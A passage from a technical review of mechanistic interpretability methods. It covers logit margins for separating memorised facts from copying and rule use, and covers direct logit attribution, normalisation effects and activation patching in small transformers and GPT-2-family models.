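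With random answers, the strongest-competitor margin on held-out keys will usually be negative rather than zero, because the assigned answer is only one of many and the model may give another a much higher logit. The evidence for storage is therefore the difference between the trained and held-out margins, which would be small if a rule produced the answers.

The retrieval model should be tested on held-out prompts rather than held-out keys. Its mean margin was 12.8 on training prompts and 11.8 on test prompts, so memorising individual prompts can explain little of the margin. The same researcher trained a similar model to predict the next token in a single story of 1,168 tokens. It reached 100% accuracy on the training passages, but its accuracy on test passages fell from 7.7% after the first epoch (one pass through the training data) to 2.6% at the end. One would expect a gap this large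 from memorisation.

Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, used held-out sums to test whether a model's size affects which source it uses. They trained four sizes of transformer on single-digit additions and subtractions, leaving out the four problems that combine 5 and 7 (5+7, 7+5, 5−7 and 7−5). They trained separate models of the same designs on 50 statements about capital cities.

| Parameters in the arithmetic model | Held-out sums correct | Capitals recalled |
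|---|---|---|
| 1,460 | 40 of 40 | 8% |
| 5,260 | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 19,940 | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 10.6 million | 0 of 40 | 100% |

Barron and White conclude that there is a trade-off between memorising and extrapolating. They argue that the smallest model had no room to memorise the sums and had to learn some of their structure, while the larger ones memorised them and failed to extrapolate. When they trained each design on both tasks together, no model solved the held-out sums.

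The evidence for this is weak. The 40 attempts cover only four sums, with ten samples each. Barron and White report each model's best evaluation during training, and the evaluation included the held-out sums, so this selection makes a perfect score more likely. The smallest model did reach 100% several times. But on sums with numbers up to 19, it got none of the additions and under 5% of the subtractions right, so what it had learned was much narrower than addition.

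Margins would also have been more informative than sampled answers. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 7% on every attempt still has about a one in twenty chance of failing 40 times in a row. The larger models' score of 0 out of 40 could therefore mean that they ranked the right sum a close second or nowhere near the top.

### Prompts with and without the answer

To test for copying, one can measure the margin with only the key in the prompt and again with the answer added. If the strongest-competitor margin is positive with only the key in the prompt, copying can't explain it. The increase when the answer is added measures how much the added text helps. This can differ from the copying mechanism's contribution, because the extra text can also change how the model processes the key.

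Measuring recall without the answer in the prompt matters most when a model seems to ignore its memory. Given a false statement about who wrote a book, small language models almost never named the real author. Fouilhé and colleagues checked whether those models could name the author when nothing contradicted it. GPT-2 at every size, and Pythia (a family of open research models) up to 2.8 billion parameters, named none of the authors correctly, so they had no usable memory for the prompt to override. But models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled 85% or more of capitals without a conflict, so their answers under conflict reflect competition between memory and prompt.

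Fouilhé and colleagues also compared the log-probability of each correct answer with that of one random wrong answer that was not in the prompt. The correct answer had the higher log-probability at least half the time for every model and every type of fact, including types on which the model's own answers were never right. The researchers take this as a sign that the weights favour the correct answer. Guessing would give half, so the lowest scores are no evidence of memory. Scores well above half would be better evidence, but only that the model can tell the right answer from a random wrong one.

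### Prompts that contradict the stored fact

A false statement in the prompt turns the margin into a direct comparison between two sources. In the earlier example about Poland, the margin of Warsaw over London is positive when memory wins and negative when copying does. Fouilhé and colleagues followed this comparison through the network by applying the unembedding after every layer, as Mann and colleagues did, and computed

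$$\Delta_\ell = \log P_\ell(\text{answer in the prompt}) - \log P_\ell(\text{memorised answer})$$

for the first token of each answer. Here $\ell$ is the layer, and a positive value favours the prompt. They averaged it over 500 prompts per condition in 31 models, from the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to a Qwen3 model with 32 billion. In every model family, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the layers.

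This may not hold for the small transformers that researchers train on invented facts. The smallest model in the study has about 120,000 times as many weights as the 45-fact model, and a one-layer transformer has no second half of layers. Weak recall also complicates the results for the study's smaller models. Even without any conflict, Pythia with 160 million parameters got only 13% of the facts right across all types, so a gap in favour of the prompt may just mean that the model lacked the fact. The method also detects a preference only once it is in a form that the final unembedding can decode, so it could miss a preference that earlier layers encode differently.

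Irrelevant changes other than rewording the question also shift the balance between the two answers. Stating the falsehood twice instead of once made every Pythia model favour the prompt's answer on 85% to 97% of prompts. Adding 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant biology between the false statement and the question raised that share from 29% to 93% for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, but the same text had the opposite effect on many Qwen3 and Ministral models. A margin from one contradicting prompt is therefore a poor measure of how securely a model has stored a fact.

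Adding "not" to the prompt is more useful for identifying copying. When the prompt said that the capital is *not* London, the largest Pythia model favoured London 42 percentage points less often, while the smallest hardly changed. A mechanism that repeats whichever city appears in the prompt, regardless of what the sentence claims, would behave like the smallest model.

### Models trained with and without the fact

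Held-out keys and trained keys are different facts, and some may be harder than others. A cleaner comparison uses the same fact in models that did and did not train on it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, developed this for language models from an earlier definition for classifiers. The counterfactual memorisation of an example $x$ is

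$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}[M(x) \mid x \in S] - \mathbb{E}[M(x) \mid x \notin S]$$

where $S$ is the training set and $M(x)$ is any measure of how well the model does on $x$. The averages run over many models trained on different random subsets.

Training a new pair of models for every example would take too much compute. Zhang and colleagues instead trained 400 models per dataset, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Each document was in the training set of about 100 models and missing from about 300, so they could score every document with the same 400 models. Their measure $M$ was the share of tokens that the model predicted correctly.

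The scores were higher for unusual text than for formulaic text. An announcement printed entirely in capitals scored 0.65. A stock-market article written to a template scored only 0.04 because models could predict it from the many near-copies in their training data. The hardest documents also scored low, since even models trained on them failed to learn them.

The definition does not require accuracy, so a margin can replace $M$. Suppose a random fact has an average margin of 6 in models trained on it and −3 in the others. Its counterfactual margin is the difference, 9. If the sum 7+4 has an average margin of 6 in models trained on it and 5.5 in the others, its counterfactual margin is only 0.5, and almost all of its margin comes from what the models learned from other sums.

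A low score doesn't prove that the model is using a rule. If the training data contains a fact in two wordings and only one is deleted, the model can still learn the fact from the other, so the score will be low even though the fact is stored in the weights. Researchers can delete every copy of a fact they invented, but they can rarely do this with text from the internet.

A model trained on a quarter of a fact set has far fewer facts sharing the same weights, so cross-talk should be lower and its margins may be larger than in a model trained on the full set. For a model near its storage capacity, leaving out about 5% of the facts from each training set would be better. With 400 models, each fact would still be missing from about 20 of them.

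### Memorised exceptions to a rule

A prompt that contradicts a stored fact can help distinguish recall from copying. To distinguish recall from applying a rule, researchers can train a model on examples that break the rule. *Reason to Rote* describes a four-layer transformer trained on 40,000 four-digit additions, 5% of them with a wrong sum. For example, 3012 + 2473 might be labelled 7143 instead of 5485. Every digit of the wrong sum differed from the digit in the same position of the true sum, so correct addition couldn't produce any part of it. The natural measure is the logit of the memorised first digit, 7, minus that of the true first digit, 5.

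By about step 4,000 of training, the model gave the true answer for nearly all the mislabelled sums, although its training data contained only wrong answers for them. From about step 5,000 it began to memorise the wrong labels, and by the end it reproduced nearly all of them while still adding new sums correctly.

In at least half of the mislabelled cases, the model calculated the right answer and then replaced it with the memorised one. The researchers used the same layer-by-layer method to see which digit ranked first. One layer before the end, the true digit ranked first for about 50% of the mislabelled sums and the memorised digit for about 10%, which is no better than guessing. After the last layer, the figures were close to 0% and 100%.

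The researchers got a similar result when they added the correct first digit to the prompt. The model then completed the true sum almost perfectly, even though it had memorised a different answer. A large final margin for a memorised answer therefore doesn't mean that the model lacks the rule, or even that it failed to apply it.

In ordinary arithmetic data, the rule and the memorised answer agree, which makes them harder to separate. In *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026) studied a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Models on this task can memorise their training pairs long before they learn to add, a delay known as grokking. At one checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training), the model got 100% of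 the training pairs right but only 51% of the others. If the rule worked equally often on training pairs and the others, about half of the training answers still depended on memory.

The modular-addition model eventually answered every pair correctly. It has roughly ten times as many weights as the 20,000-parameter model that failed all of Barron and White's held-out sums, so room to memorise doesn't by itself prevent a model from learning a rule. It also trained for far more passes through its data and with a strong penalty on large weights, and either could explain the difference.

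Fuentes and colleagues asked whether an internal feature of the rule predicts the margin. The trained network represents numbers as angles on circles and adds them in a way similar to multiplying complex numbers. Exact multiplication would turn a tiny circle of inputs into another circle, but parts of the trained network turn it into an ellipse. The size of the Beltrami coefficient measures this distortion, from 0 if the circle stays a circle to 1 if it collapses into a line.

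At the checkpoint with 51% accuracy, the distortion was almost uncorrelated with the correct-logit margin on 8,939 pairs that the model had not trained on. For each of the five frequencies that the network uses for addition, the rank correlation was at most 0.026 in size, far below the 0.20 chosen in advance as the smallest meaningful effect. The sum of the lengths of the two input embeddings had a stronger correlation with the margin, of −0.089, though that is also weak.

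How accurately one part of the network follows the ideal geometry therefore barely helps predict a margin. Margins may still be related to the rule, because the distortion is a property of one component at one frequency, while the margin depends on the whole model. The comparison also comes from a single training run, Fuentes and colleagues don't define the margin, and they had to reconstruct the analysis script because the original was lost.

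Another of their measurements looks more promising for separating rule from memory. They found that the five frequencies accounted for 2.8% of the variation in the logits at epoch 2,400 and 96.9% at epoch 40,000. Since a margin is a difference between logits, one could split it into the part that follows these frequencies and the remainder. On trained pairs, a large remainder would suggest memorisation. The split would be imperfect, because a memorised answer could also contain some of the same frequencies.

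### The source can change during training

The model with mislabelled sums learned to add before it memorised the exceptions, while the modular-addition model memorised before it learned the rule. Copying can also develop late: *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) reports that a small transformer learned which tokens commonly follow which, an association in its weights, faster than it learned to copy from earlier in the prompt. In a version of the retrieval task with names and words, accuracy on new prompts rose from 39% to 92% in only five epochs.

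A source may also fade. Li and Sreedhar, in *What a Small Autoregressive Transformer Briefly Learns and Then Forgets*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, trained a model with 11.5 million parameters on text resembling simple children's stories. They tested it repeatedly during training with small probes. Most probes of word associations gave stable results across five random starts. Three of the eight probes of sentence structure rose to a peak between steps 180 and 2,130 and then fell in every run:

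| Probe | Peak | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| End of sentence | 74% | 24% |
| Continuation after a modal verb | 87% | 66% |
| Order of adjectives | 89% | 64% |

These scores are percentages, not logit margins, so the fall from 74% to 24% could come from a small or large shift in the logits. Li and Sreedhar offer the result as a source of hypotheses at one small scale. A word association is also not quite the same as a fact with a single correct answer.

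*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) discusses other small models in which a general solution appears and then gives way to memorisation. If memorising achieves a lower loss, that would explain why the models end up memorising, but not why training first produces the less accurate general solution and then replaces it.

A control comparison applies only to the checkpoint on which it was made. For example, a held-out test at the end of training can't establish what produced a margin halfway through.

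### Whether a stored fact has readable steps

These comparisons would be less necessary if researchers could recognise a stored fact by inspecting a network's internals. The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind argues that purely memorised facts may have no recognisable form. The team had earlier isolated five MLP layers, with about 50,000 neurons, that Pythia-2.8B uses to look up the sports of 1,500 athletes. The researchers could not explain how those layers perform the lookup, and then asked whether an explanation was possible in principle.

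They distinguish features that many inputs share, such as having the first name George, from features of a single input, such as being Michael Jordan. If a shared feature helped to predict the answers, a model could use it to generalise, which is impossible when the answers are random. Each neuron's output therefore reflects only a mixture of individual cases. A neuron might output 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge only because these numbers, added to the outputs of thousands of other neurons, give each athlete's correct sport the highest total. Each neuron raises some margins and lowers others, and training has found a combination that leaves them positive. A full explanation of such a network would be at least as long as the list of facts.

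The team treats tasks that mix a rule with memorised exceptions, such as forming English plurals, as a special case. A network that learns plurals may contain readable features for the rule but not for the exceptions.

The geometric models of Ravfogel and colleagues are a partial counterexample. The facts were random, yet the step in which the MLP selects the answer for the queried relation is general and easy to describe. But the MLP selects from answers already in the embedding table, and nothing explains why a particular row contains the answers it does. The argument therefore seems right about the lookup itself but too strong when applied to everything the network does with a fact.

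The mislabelled sums mostly support the team's view of exceptions. In one case, the model had memorised 3536 + 4028 as 6108 instead of 7564. Before memorisation, the most influential neuron for this case followed a readable pattern: it was strongly active whenever the total was between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000. Afterwards the pattern was largely unchanged, but the neuron's activation on this one sum had dropped from 2.07 to 0.18, which only the wrong label explains.

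In another experiment in *Reason to Rote*, an eight-layer model answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", where Adam's mentor is Drew and Drew's crush is Helen. Some of the training answers were random people. The model could have memorised those without working out who the mentor was, yet removing the information about the mentor from its residual stream made the memorised wrong answers less likely. Even an arbitrary answer can depend on a readable intermediate step if the network already computes that step for other questions. Finding Drew represented inside the model therefore does not show that its answer came from the rule.

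## Interventions: which parts of the network produce the margin

A network can represent Drew internally without using that representation to answer. To find which parts of a network produce a margin, researchers can split the margin into the amount each component adds, or change an internal activation and measure the margin again. These methods can give very different results for the same component.

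### The margin as a sum of contributions

Because each logit is a sum of the components' contributions, so is the margin between two answers. Leaving normalisation aside for now,

$$\ell_c - \ell_j = (u_c - u_j)\cdot x = \sum_i (u_c - u_j)\cdot x_i$$

Here $x$ is the final vector at the last position, $x_i$ is the output of component $i$, and $u_c$ and $u_j$ are the unembedding columns of the correct answer and the competitor. A component directly affects the margin only through the part of its output along $u_c - u_j$. Interpretability researchers call this decomposition direct logit attribution.

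To see how it works, take a one-layer model with only two dimensions, where France's column is (1, 0) and Peru's is (0, 1). The two numbers in each component's output are then the amounts it adds to the two logits:

| Component | Added to France | Added to Peru | Added to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of capital_of | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attention | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| MLP | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 2 |

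Attention raises the logit of the correct answer, but it raises Peru's by more, so its contribution to the margin is negative.

Negative contributions can be very large in trained models. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) divided a 12-layer model with the same design as GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) into 46,080 components, each a single MLP unit or a single channel of an attention head. For a typical prediction, the contributions against the chosen token added up to about 20 times the net total.

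The number of components that appear to matter therefore depends on how one counts. Oskin ranked them by contribution and found that the top 53 reached 90% of the net total. For the same predictions, it took 23,971 components to reach 90% of the absolute total, which ignores signs. The components outside the top 53 also contribute, but most of their contributions cancel.

### What the final normalisation changes

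GPT-2's final normalisation divides the vector by a number $\rho$ that measures its size, and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. With $\rho$ held at its measured value, the contribution of component $i$ becomes

$$\kappa_i = \frac{(u_c - u_j)\cdot(g \odot x_i)}{\rho}$$

where $g$ is the list of gains and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. (GPT-2 also subtracts the vector's mean entry and adds a learned constant. Neither prevents the margin from being a sum.)

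Dividing every contribution by the same $\rho$ leaves each one's share of the margin unchanged. But $\rho$ depends on all the components, so removing one changes it. In the example, suppose $\rho$ is the length of the final vector and every gain is 1. The full vector (5, 3) has a length of 5.83, so the normalised margin is 0.343. The embedding supplies a quarter of this margin. If the embedding is removed and the other two outputs stay the same, the vector becomes (4, 2.5), with a length of 4.72 and a normalised margin of 0.318. The normalised margin falls by only 7%, because the smaller $\rho$ offsets most of the loss.

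A fixed $\rho$ is often a reasonable approximation for comparing ordinary prompts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, note that a trained model's scaling factor varies little between examples. The approximation is less safe when removing many components at once, because that is a much larger change than switching prompts.

### Reading the margin layer by layer

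Mann, Fouilhé and their colleagues used a layer-by-layer readout, in which the margin at each layer is the total of the contributions so far. In the example, the margin before normalisation is 0.5 after the embedding, −0.5 after attention and 2 after the MLP.

The choice of $\rho$ can change which component seems most important. If every stage uses the final $\rho$, the normalised margin changes by −0.17 at the attention step and +0.43 at the MLP step. If each stage uses the length of its own vector, the changes are −0.60 and +0.50, and attention seems to matter more than the MLP. Using the final $\rho$ throughout makes the steps equal the components' contributions.

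A negative margin after attention doesn't mean that the model has confused Paris with Lima, because the attention output also carries the subject's identity, which the MLP needs to find the answer and the unembedding may not be able to decode. Oskin found direct evidence of this problem in the middle layers. The correlation between what one component writes, as decoded by the unembedding, and what a later component responds to was −0.02. It rose to 0.28 when both were described in the later layer's own representation. A flat margin in the early layers is therefore weak evidence that they contribute nothing to recall.

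### A contribution is not the effect of removal

Without attention, the MLP receives no information that the question is about Paris. Suppose its output then falls to (1, 1). Adding the embedding gives a final vector of (2, 1.5), so the margin before normalisation is 0.5. Attention's direct contribution was −1, so from that alone we would expect removing attention to raise the margin from 2 to 3. The margin falls to 0.5 instead because attention increases it mainly through its effect on the MLP's output.

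In Oskin's 12-layer model, removing components usually had a smaller effect than their contributions predicted. Oskin set the components with the largest contributions to zero at the position being predicted and ran the rest of the model again. The correct logit fell by 42% of the predicted amount after removing 4 components, 50% after 16 and 47% after 64.

Oskin attributes the difference to the remaining components, which compute something different once the others are removed. Normalisation could also explain some of it. Oskin notes that removing components shrinks the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number. This would raise a positive logit, and the correct logit in this model was typically about 12, so part of the drop would be hidden. The experiment doesn't show how much of the difference comes from each.

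### The raw logit can move the wrong way

Researchers who remove components have to choose whether to measure the change in the correct logit or in the margin. The logit and the margin can move in opposite directions. In the example, deleting only attention's direct output lowers France's logit from 5 to 4 but raises its margin from 2 to 3.

Oskin removed increasing numbers of components from four models and measured how often the correct logit and its margin over the strongest competitor moved in opposite directions. The middle columns below give the share of cases in which they did, for the typical and the worst number of removed components. The last column counts the times that removing more components seemed to do less damage when measured by the raw logit.

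| Model | Typical correct logit | Disagreement, median | Disagreement, worst | Reversals in the raw logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oskin's own model | 12.3 | 3% | 17% | 0 |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | −77.8 | 39% | 45% | 4 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 5.3 | 30% | 40% | 2 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 23.6 | 5% | 17% | 0 |

The margin had no reversals in any of the four. In GPT-2, removing the components that most supported an answer even appeared to help that answer when measured by the raw logit.

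GPT-2's result is less surprising given that raw logits have an arbitrary baseline. If most of a logit of −77.8 scales with $1/\rho$, a 10% change in $1/\rho$ moves the logit by nearly 8, whichever token it belongs to, but moves a margin of 2 by only 0.2. Oskin describes the effect as a shift common to all logits, which cancels in the margin. Strictly, rescaling multiplies the logits, so it also changes the size of the margin, but it cannot change the sign.

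A researcher who had checked the raw logit on Oskin's own model or Qwen2.5 would have seen little sign of the problem, but using it on GPT-2 would have given the wrong direction of the effect in more than a third of cases. The predictions were ordinary next tokens rather than facts, and the models are far larger than the 45-fact model. But the rescaling Oskin describes doesn't depend on size, so it could distort raw logits in any transformer with a final normalisation.

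### Activation patching, step by step

Deleting a component gives the rest of the network an input it may never have received in training. Activation patching partly avoids this problem by replacing the component's activation with one from another prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it over deletion in most situations, partly because the second prompt lets researchers choose which information to change.

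Take (Paris, capital_of), whose answer is France, as the clean prompt. The corrupted prompt is (Lima, capital_of), whose answer is Peru. The margin is always France's logit minus Peru's. To test whether an activation can restore the clean answer, a researcher

1. runs the clean prompt and saves the activation,
2. runs the corrupted prompt and records its margin, and
3. runs the corrupted prompt again with the saved activation in place of its own, letting everything after that point recompute.

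Zhang and Nanda express the result as a share of the gap between the clean and corrupted margins:

$$\text{restored} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A score of 0 means the patch did not change the margin, and a score of 1 means it restored the full clean margin. Scores can also be negative or above 1.

In the example, the clean margin is 2. Let the contributions on the corrupted prompt be 0.5 from the embedding, −0.5 from attention and −3 from the MLP, for a margin of −3. Without normalisation, the patches give:

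| Copied from the Paris run into the Lima run | Margin | Restored |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −3 | 0% |
| Attention output | 2 | 100% |
| Attention output, but only where it enters the logits directly | −3.5 | −10% |
| Attention output, but only where the MLP reads it | 2.5 | 110% |
| MLP output | 2.5 | 110% |

Copying the full attention output restores the whole margin, since nothing else at the last position differs between the two prompts. The next two rows use path patching, which changes what one later component receives and leaves the other routes unchanged. Attention slightly reduces the margin through its direct route but restores more than 100% of it through the MLP. The scores for attention and the MLP add up to 210% because much of the same information passes through both, so they can't be shares of responsibility.

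The reverse experiment copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean one and measures how much of the margin it destroys. The damage is

$$\text{broken} = \frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{patched}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Copying Lima's MLP output into the Paris run gives a margin of 0.5 − 1 − 3 = −3.5, so the patch lowers the margin by 110% of the gap between the two runs. Restoring the MLP also scores 110%, but the scores in the two directions often differ in real networks.

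### Restoring and breaking

Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain why breaking and restoring inputs can give different results. With an AND gate, a component works only if two others supply the right input. Breaking either input disrupts the answer, but restoring only one in a corrupted run does nothing because the other is still wrong. With an OR gate, either input is enough, so restoring one recovers the answer and breaking one has no effect.

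Looking up a two-token fact can behave like an AND gate that needs both the subject and the relation. If the corrupted prompt changes both, restoring only the information about the subject, such as Paris, doesn't specify which fact about Paris to retrieve. Restoring an MLP unit that has already combined both tokens could recover the answer on its own. A restoration experiment might therefore find that unit and miss the attention head that supplied its input. Disrupting each activation in turn would find both.

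The choice of corrupted prompt also limits what patching can find. Replacing Paris with Lima shows where the model processes the subject, while replacing capital_of with another relation shows where it processes the relation. A component that raises the logits of all countries would behave the same for Paris and Lima, so the Paris–Lima comparison would miss it even if the answer depended on it.

Memorised text gives a practical example of the two directions. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) studied passages that the open language model GPT-Neo-125M had learned word for word. They shortened each prompt until the model's top token no longer matched the memorised passage. At that position, they measured the memorised token's logit minus the logit of the token the model preferred.

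Lasy and colleagues then searched for circuits, small sets of components and connections that reproduce a behaviour. Circuits that prevented the model from reciting Wikipedia text also worked on code, emails and web pages, but those that induced recitation depended more on the kind of text. A component that can stop a memorised output therefore cannot necessarily produce one in other kinds of text. They used the margin only where both runs predicted the same next position, because the margin is less meaningful once the runs have continued with different words.

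### Probability and margin disagree on GPT-2 XL

The outcome measure can affect where a fact seems to be stored. Zhang and Nanda showed this in 2023 with GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters. An influential earlier study had concluded that such models recall facts in their middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject (the end of "Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is in").

Zhang and Nanda corrupted the subject in two ways, either replacing it with a similar one, such as the Colosseum, or adding random noise to its embeddings. They then restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, at every position, and added up the effects over all layers. They compared the total for the subject's last token with the total for its middle tokens.

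| Corruption | Last token's effect relative to the middle tokens, by probability | The same, by margin |
|---|---|---|
| Similar subject | 4.33 times | 1.22 times |
| Random noise | 1.74 times | 0.77 times |

When the subject is replaced with a similar one, both measures rank the last token highest, but it appears dominant only when measured by probability. When noise is added instead, the margin ranks the middle tokens above the last one.

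The softmax can turn a modest difference between two patches' effects on the log-odds into a much larger difference in probability. Suppose the correct answer starts with log-odds of −4, or a probability of 1.8%. A patch that adds 4 to the log-odds raises the probability to 50%, a gain of 48 percentage points. A patch that adds 2 raises it to only 12%, a gain of 10 points. The first patch has twice the effect of the second in log-odds but almost five times the effect in probability.

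Other choices in the earlier study's method also made the result look sharper. Adding noise to the subject gave a middle-layer peak two to five times as high as replacing it with a similar subject. Restoring several layers together gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone, and the single-layer peak was fairly weak. The evidence that GPT-2 XL recalls facts in a few middle layers is therefore weaker than the original result suggested, though these comparisons don't rule it out.

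Zhang and Nanda prefer swapping in a similar subject to adding noise, because noise can disrupt the mechanism under study. They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is Mary. On clean prompts, the attention heads that copy the name placed 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. With noise added, they placed 0.26 on the correct name and 0.21 on the other. Noise is unnecessary in the 45-fact model because changing one token of a fact always gives another fact from the training set.

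### The case for the margin in patching

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the margin most when measures disagree, mainly because it matches how a transformer works. A component that always adds 1 to the margin gets the same score whatever the rest of the network is doing, but its effect on the probability could be large or negligible, depending on the starting probability.

The margin also captures partial effects. If it starts at −5 and three components raise it by 3, 3 and 2, none of them makes the answer correct alone, so each would score zero on accuracy. Using accuracy can also mean crediting the whole effect to one component that happens to push the answer past its competitor. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend continuous measures for finding components, but consider accuracy a good final test of whether a proposed set can do the task.

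Probability can also miss components that harm the correct answer, because it can't fall below zero. On the task with names, Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. For one harmful head, that meant a score below −0.027. The corrupted prompt gave the correct name a probability of only 0.03, so the head would have had to remove nearly all of it. It scored −0.022, so they missed it using probability but detected it using the margin.

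As noted earlier, general damage can raise the margin, especially on corrupted prompts, where the model starts out favouring the wrong answer. For memorised facts, it would also help to measure the strongest-competitor margin, since a patch might restore France's lead over Peru while a third country still has the highest logit.

### A circuit can exceed the full model's margin

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) argue against using the margin to search for circuits. Their algorithm starts at the output and works backwards, replacing the value of one connection at a time with its value from a corrupted prompt. It permanently removes the connection if the outcome changes by less than a chosen threshold.

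An early version of the algorithm maximised the margin on the task with names, and in one run the margin of the remaining network ranged from 1.5 to 5.0. The circuit other researchers had already found for the task had a margin of 3.55. An algorithm can exceed the full model's margin by keeping the components that raise it and removing those that lower it. In the two-dimensional example, deleting attention's direct contribution raises the margin from 2 to 3, but the remaining network describes the original less accurately.

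Conmy and colleagues recommend the KL divergence instead, which compares the altered model's probabilities for all next tokens with the full model's. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so removing a negative component can't improve it. In tests against the known circuit, their algorithm scored 0.87 with the KL divergence and 0.59 with the margin, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recovery scores 1.

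These results are a good reason not to maximise the margin in this kind of search, but they don't show that the margin is a poor measure of a component's effect. A different search method in the same study scored slightly higher with the margin than with the KL divergence, 0.84 to 0.79. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the KL divergence also responds to changes unrelated to the fact. Even with the KL divergence, Conmy and colleagues recovered the negative heads only by using very small thresholds.

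For a fact set, a reasonable compromise would be to require a circuit to match the full model's margin on each fact, and to report the circuit's KL divergence as well.

### Backup components

Removing a component may also cause other components to compensate, which makes the removed one look less important than it is. On the task with names, when researchers disabled a head that copies the correct name, another head that was normally less active partly replaced it. Heimersheim and Nanda argue that the compensation is usually incomplete. They cite a study in which backup components restored about 70% of the lost effect, leaving about 30% visible.

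If backups restore 70% of a removed component's contribution, the margin can still reflect the missing 30%, while accuracy often would not change. For example, if the component contributes 4 to a margin of 6 and backups restore 2.8, the margin falls to 4.8 and the answer stays correct. But a small drop is ambiguous, because removing a component that contributed only 1.2 and had no backup could produce the same drop. Comparing the drop with the component's direct contribution helps to tell these cases apart.

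Redundancy may also mean that no single set of components is the only source of an answer. Oskin looked for small sets that could produce a prediction with every other component at that position set to zero, and counted a set as sufficient if its strongest-competitor margin was positive. The typical set had eight components, and random sets of the same size were never sufficient. When Oskin ran the search from two different starting points, a fifth of the pairs of sets had no component in common. Finding one sufficient set therefore doesn't show that the components outside it are irrelevant.

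Such compensation is more limited in the smallest transformers. The language models in these experiments have at least 12 layers and about 124 million parameters, far more than models trained on small lists of invented facts. In a one-layer model, only the final normalisation follows the MLP, so removing the MLP's output changes the margin by its direct contribution, apart from the effect of rescaling. The MLP can still compensate for the removal of attention. Several heads in the same layer can hold overlapping information, but they run in parallel, so removing one doesn't change the output of the others.

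### A direction the model does not use

Replacing a whole MLP output is a crude intervention if the fact occupies only part of it. Researchers can instead change the activation along only one direction. Makelov and colleagues show that such a patch can move the margin exactly as expected even if the model never used that direction to produce its answer.

The simplest example is a network with three hidden units. For an input $x$, the units hold $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals $x$. Only the third unit contributes to the output, because the first has an output weight of zero and the second is always zero.

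We run the network on 1 and patch in the value from a run on 5, using the direction that combines the first two units equally. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) for 1 and (5, 0, 5) for 5. The patch projects their difference onto this direction and adds the result, (2, 2, 0), to the hidden values for 1. They become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the same output as for an input of 5, even though the patch doesn't change the third unit, which normally carries the input to the output.

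Only the first unit differs between the inputs, and only the second can affect the output. Intervening along a direction that combines them makes the variation in the first unit switch on the second, which activates a path to the output that is normally inactive.

Makelov and colleagues found the same problem in GPT-2 small on the task with names. They used an optimiser to find directions that would make the model swap the two names. One was in an MLP layer that earlier work had found to contribute little, and another in the residual stream.

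| What they patched | Average fall in the margin | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

(A negative fall means that the margin rose. A fall above 100% means that the average margin changed sign.)

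Patching one direction in the MLP removed 46.7% of the margin, while patching the entire layer slightly increased it. This contrast suggests that the direction was misleading. Makelov and colleagues tested this by removing the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix ignores. That part can't affect the answer by itself, so removing it should make little difference if the direction is genuine. The effect fell to 13.5%. The residual-stream direction's effect dropped only slightly in the same test.

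The check matters for memorised facts because some researchers edit facts by adding a single product of a value and a key to a weight matrix, which is also how an associative memory stores a fact. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to such an edit. An edit can therefore change a model's answer by activating a previously unused pathway through a layer that never stored the fact, so a successful edit is weak evidence about where the original fact was stored.

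The network might instead contain two opposing signals that normally cancel, in which case the patch would reveal part of the computation rather than create it. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle. In the three-unit example, whether the patch reveals or creates part of the computation depends on the axes used to describe the hidden layer. They argue that such hidden pairs are an unlikely explanation in real models, because almost every MLP layer between two communicating components would have to contain one.

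The same problem could arise in very small transformers. The MLP in GPT-2 small maps 3,072 units to 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space, or three quarters, have no effect on its output. The MLP in the 45-fact model maps 32 units to 8, so at least 24 dimensions have no effect, which is the same proportion. In either model, an optimiser could combine an ignored direction with an inactive one. Anyone who finds a single direction that controls the margin between France and Peru should repeat the patch without the ignored part and compare the result with that of patching the whole MLP.

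## The margin as a score, beside accuracy, probability and bits

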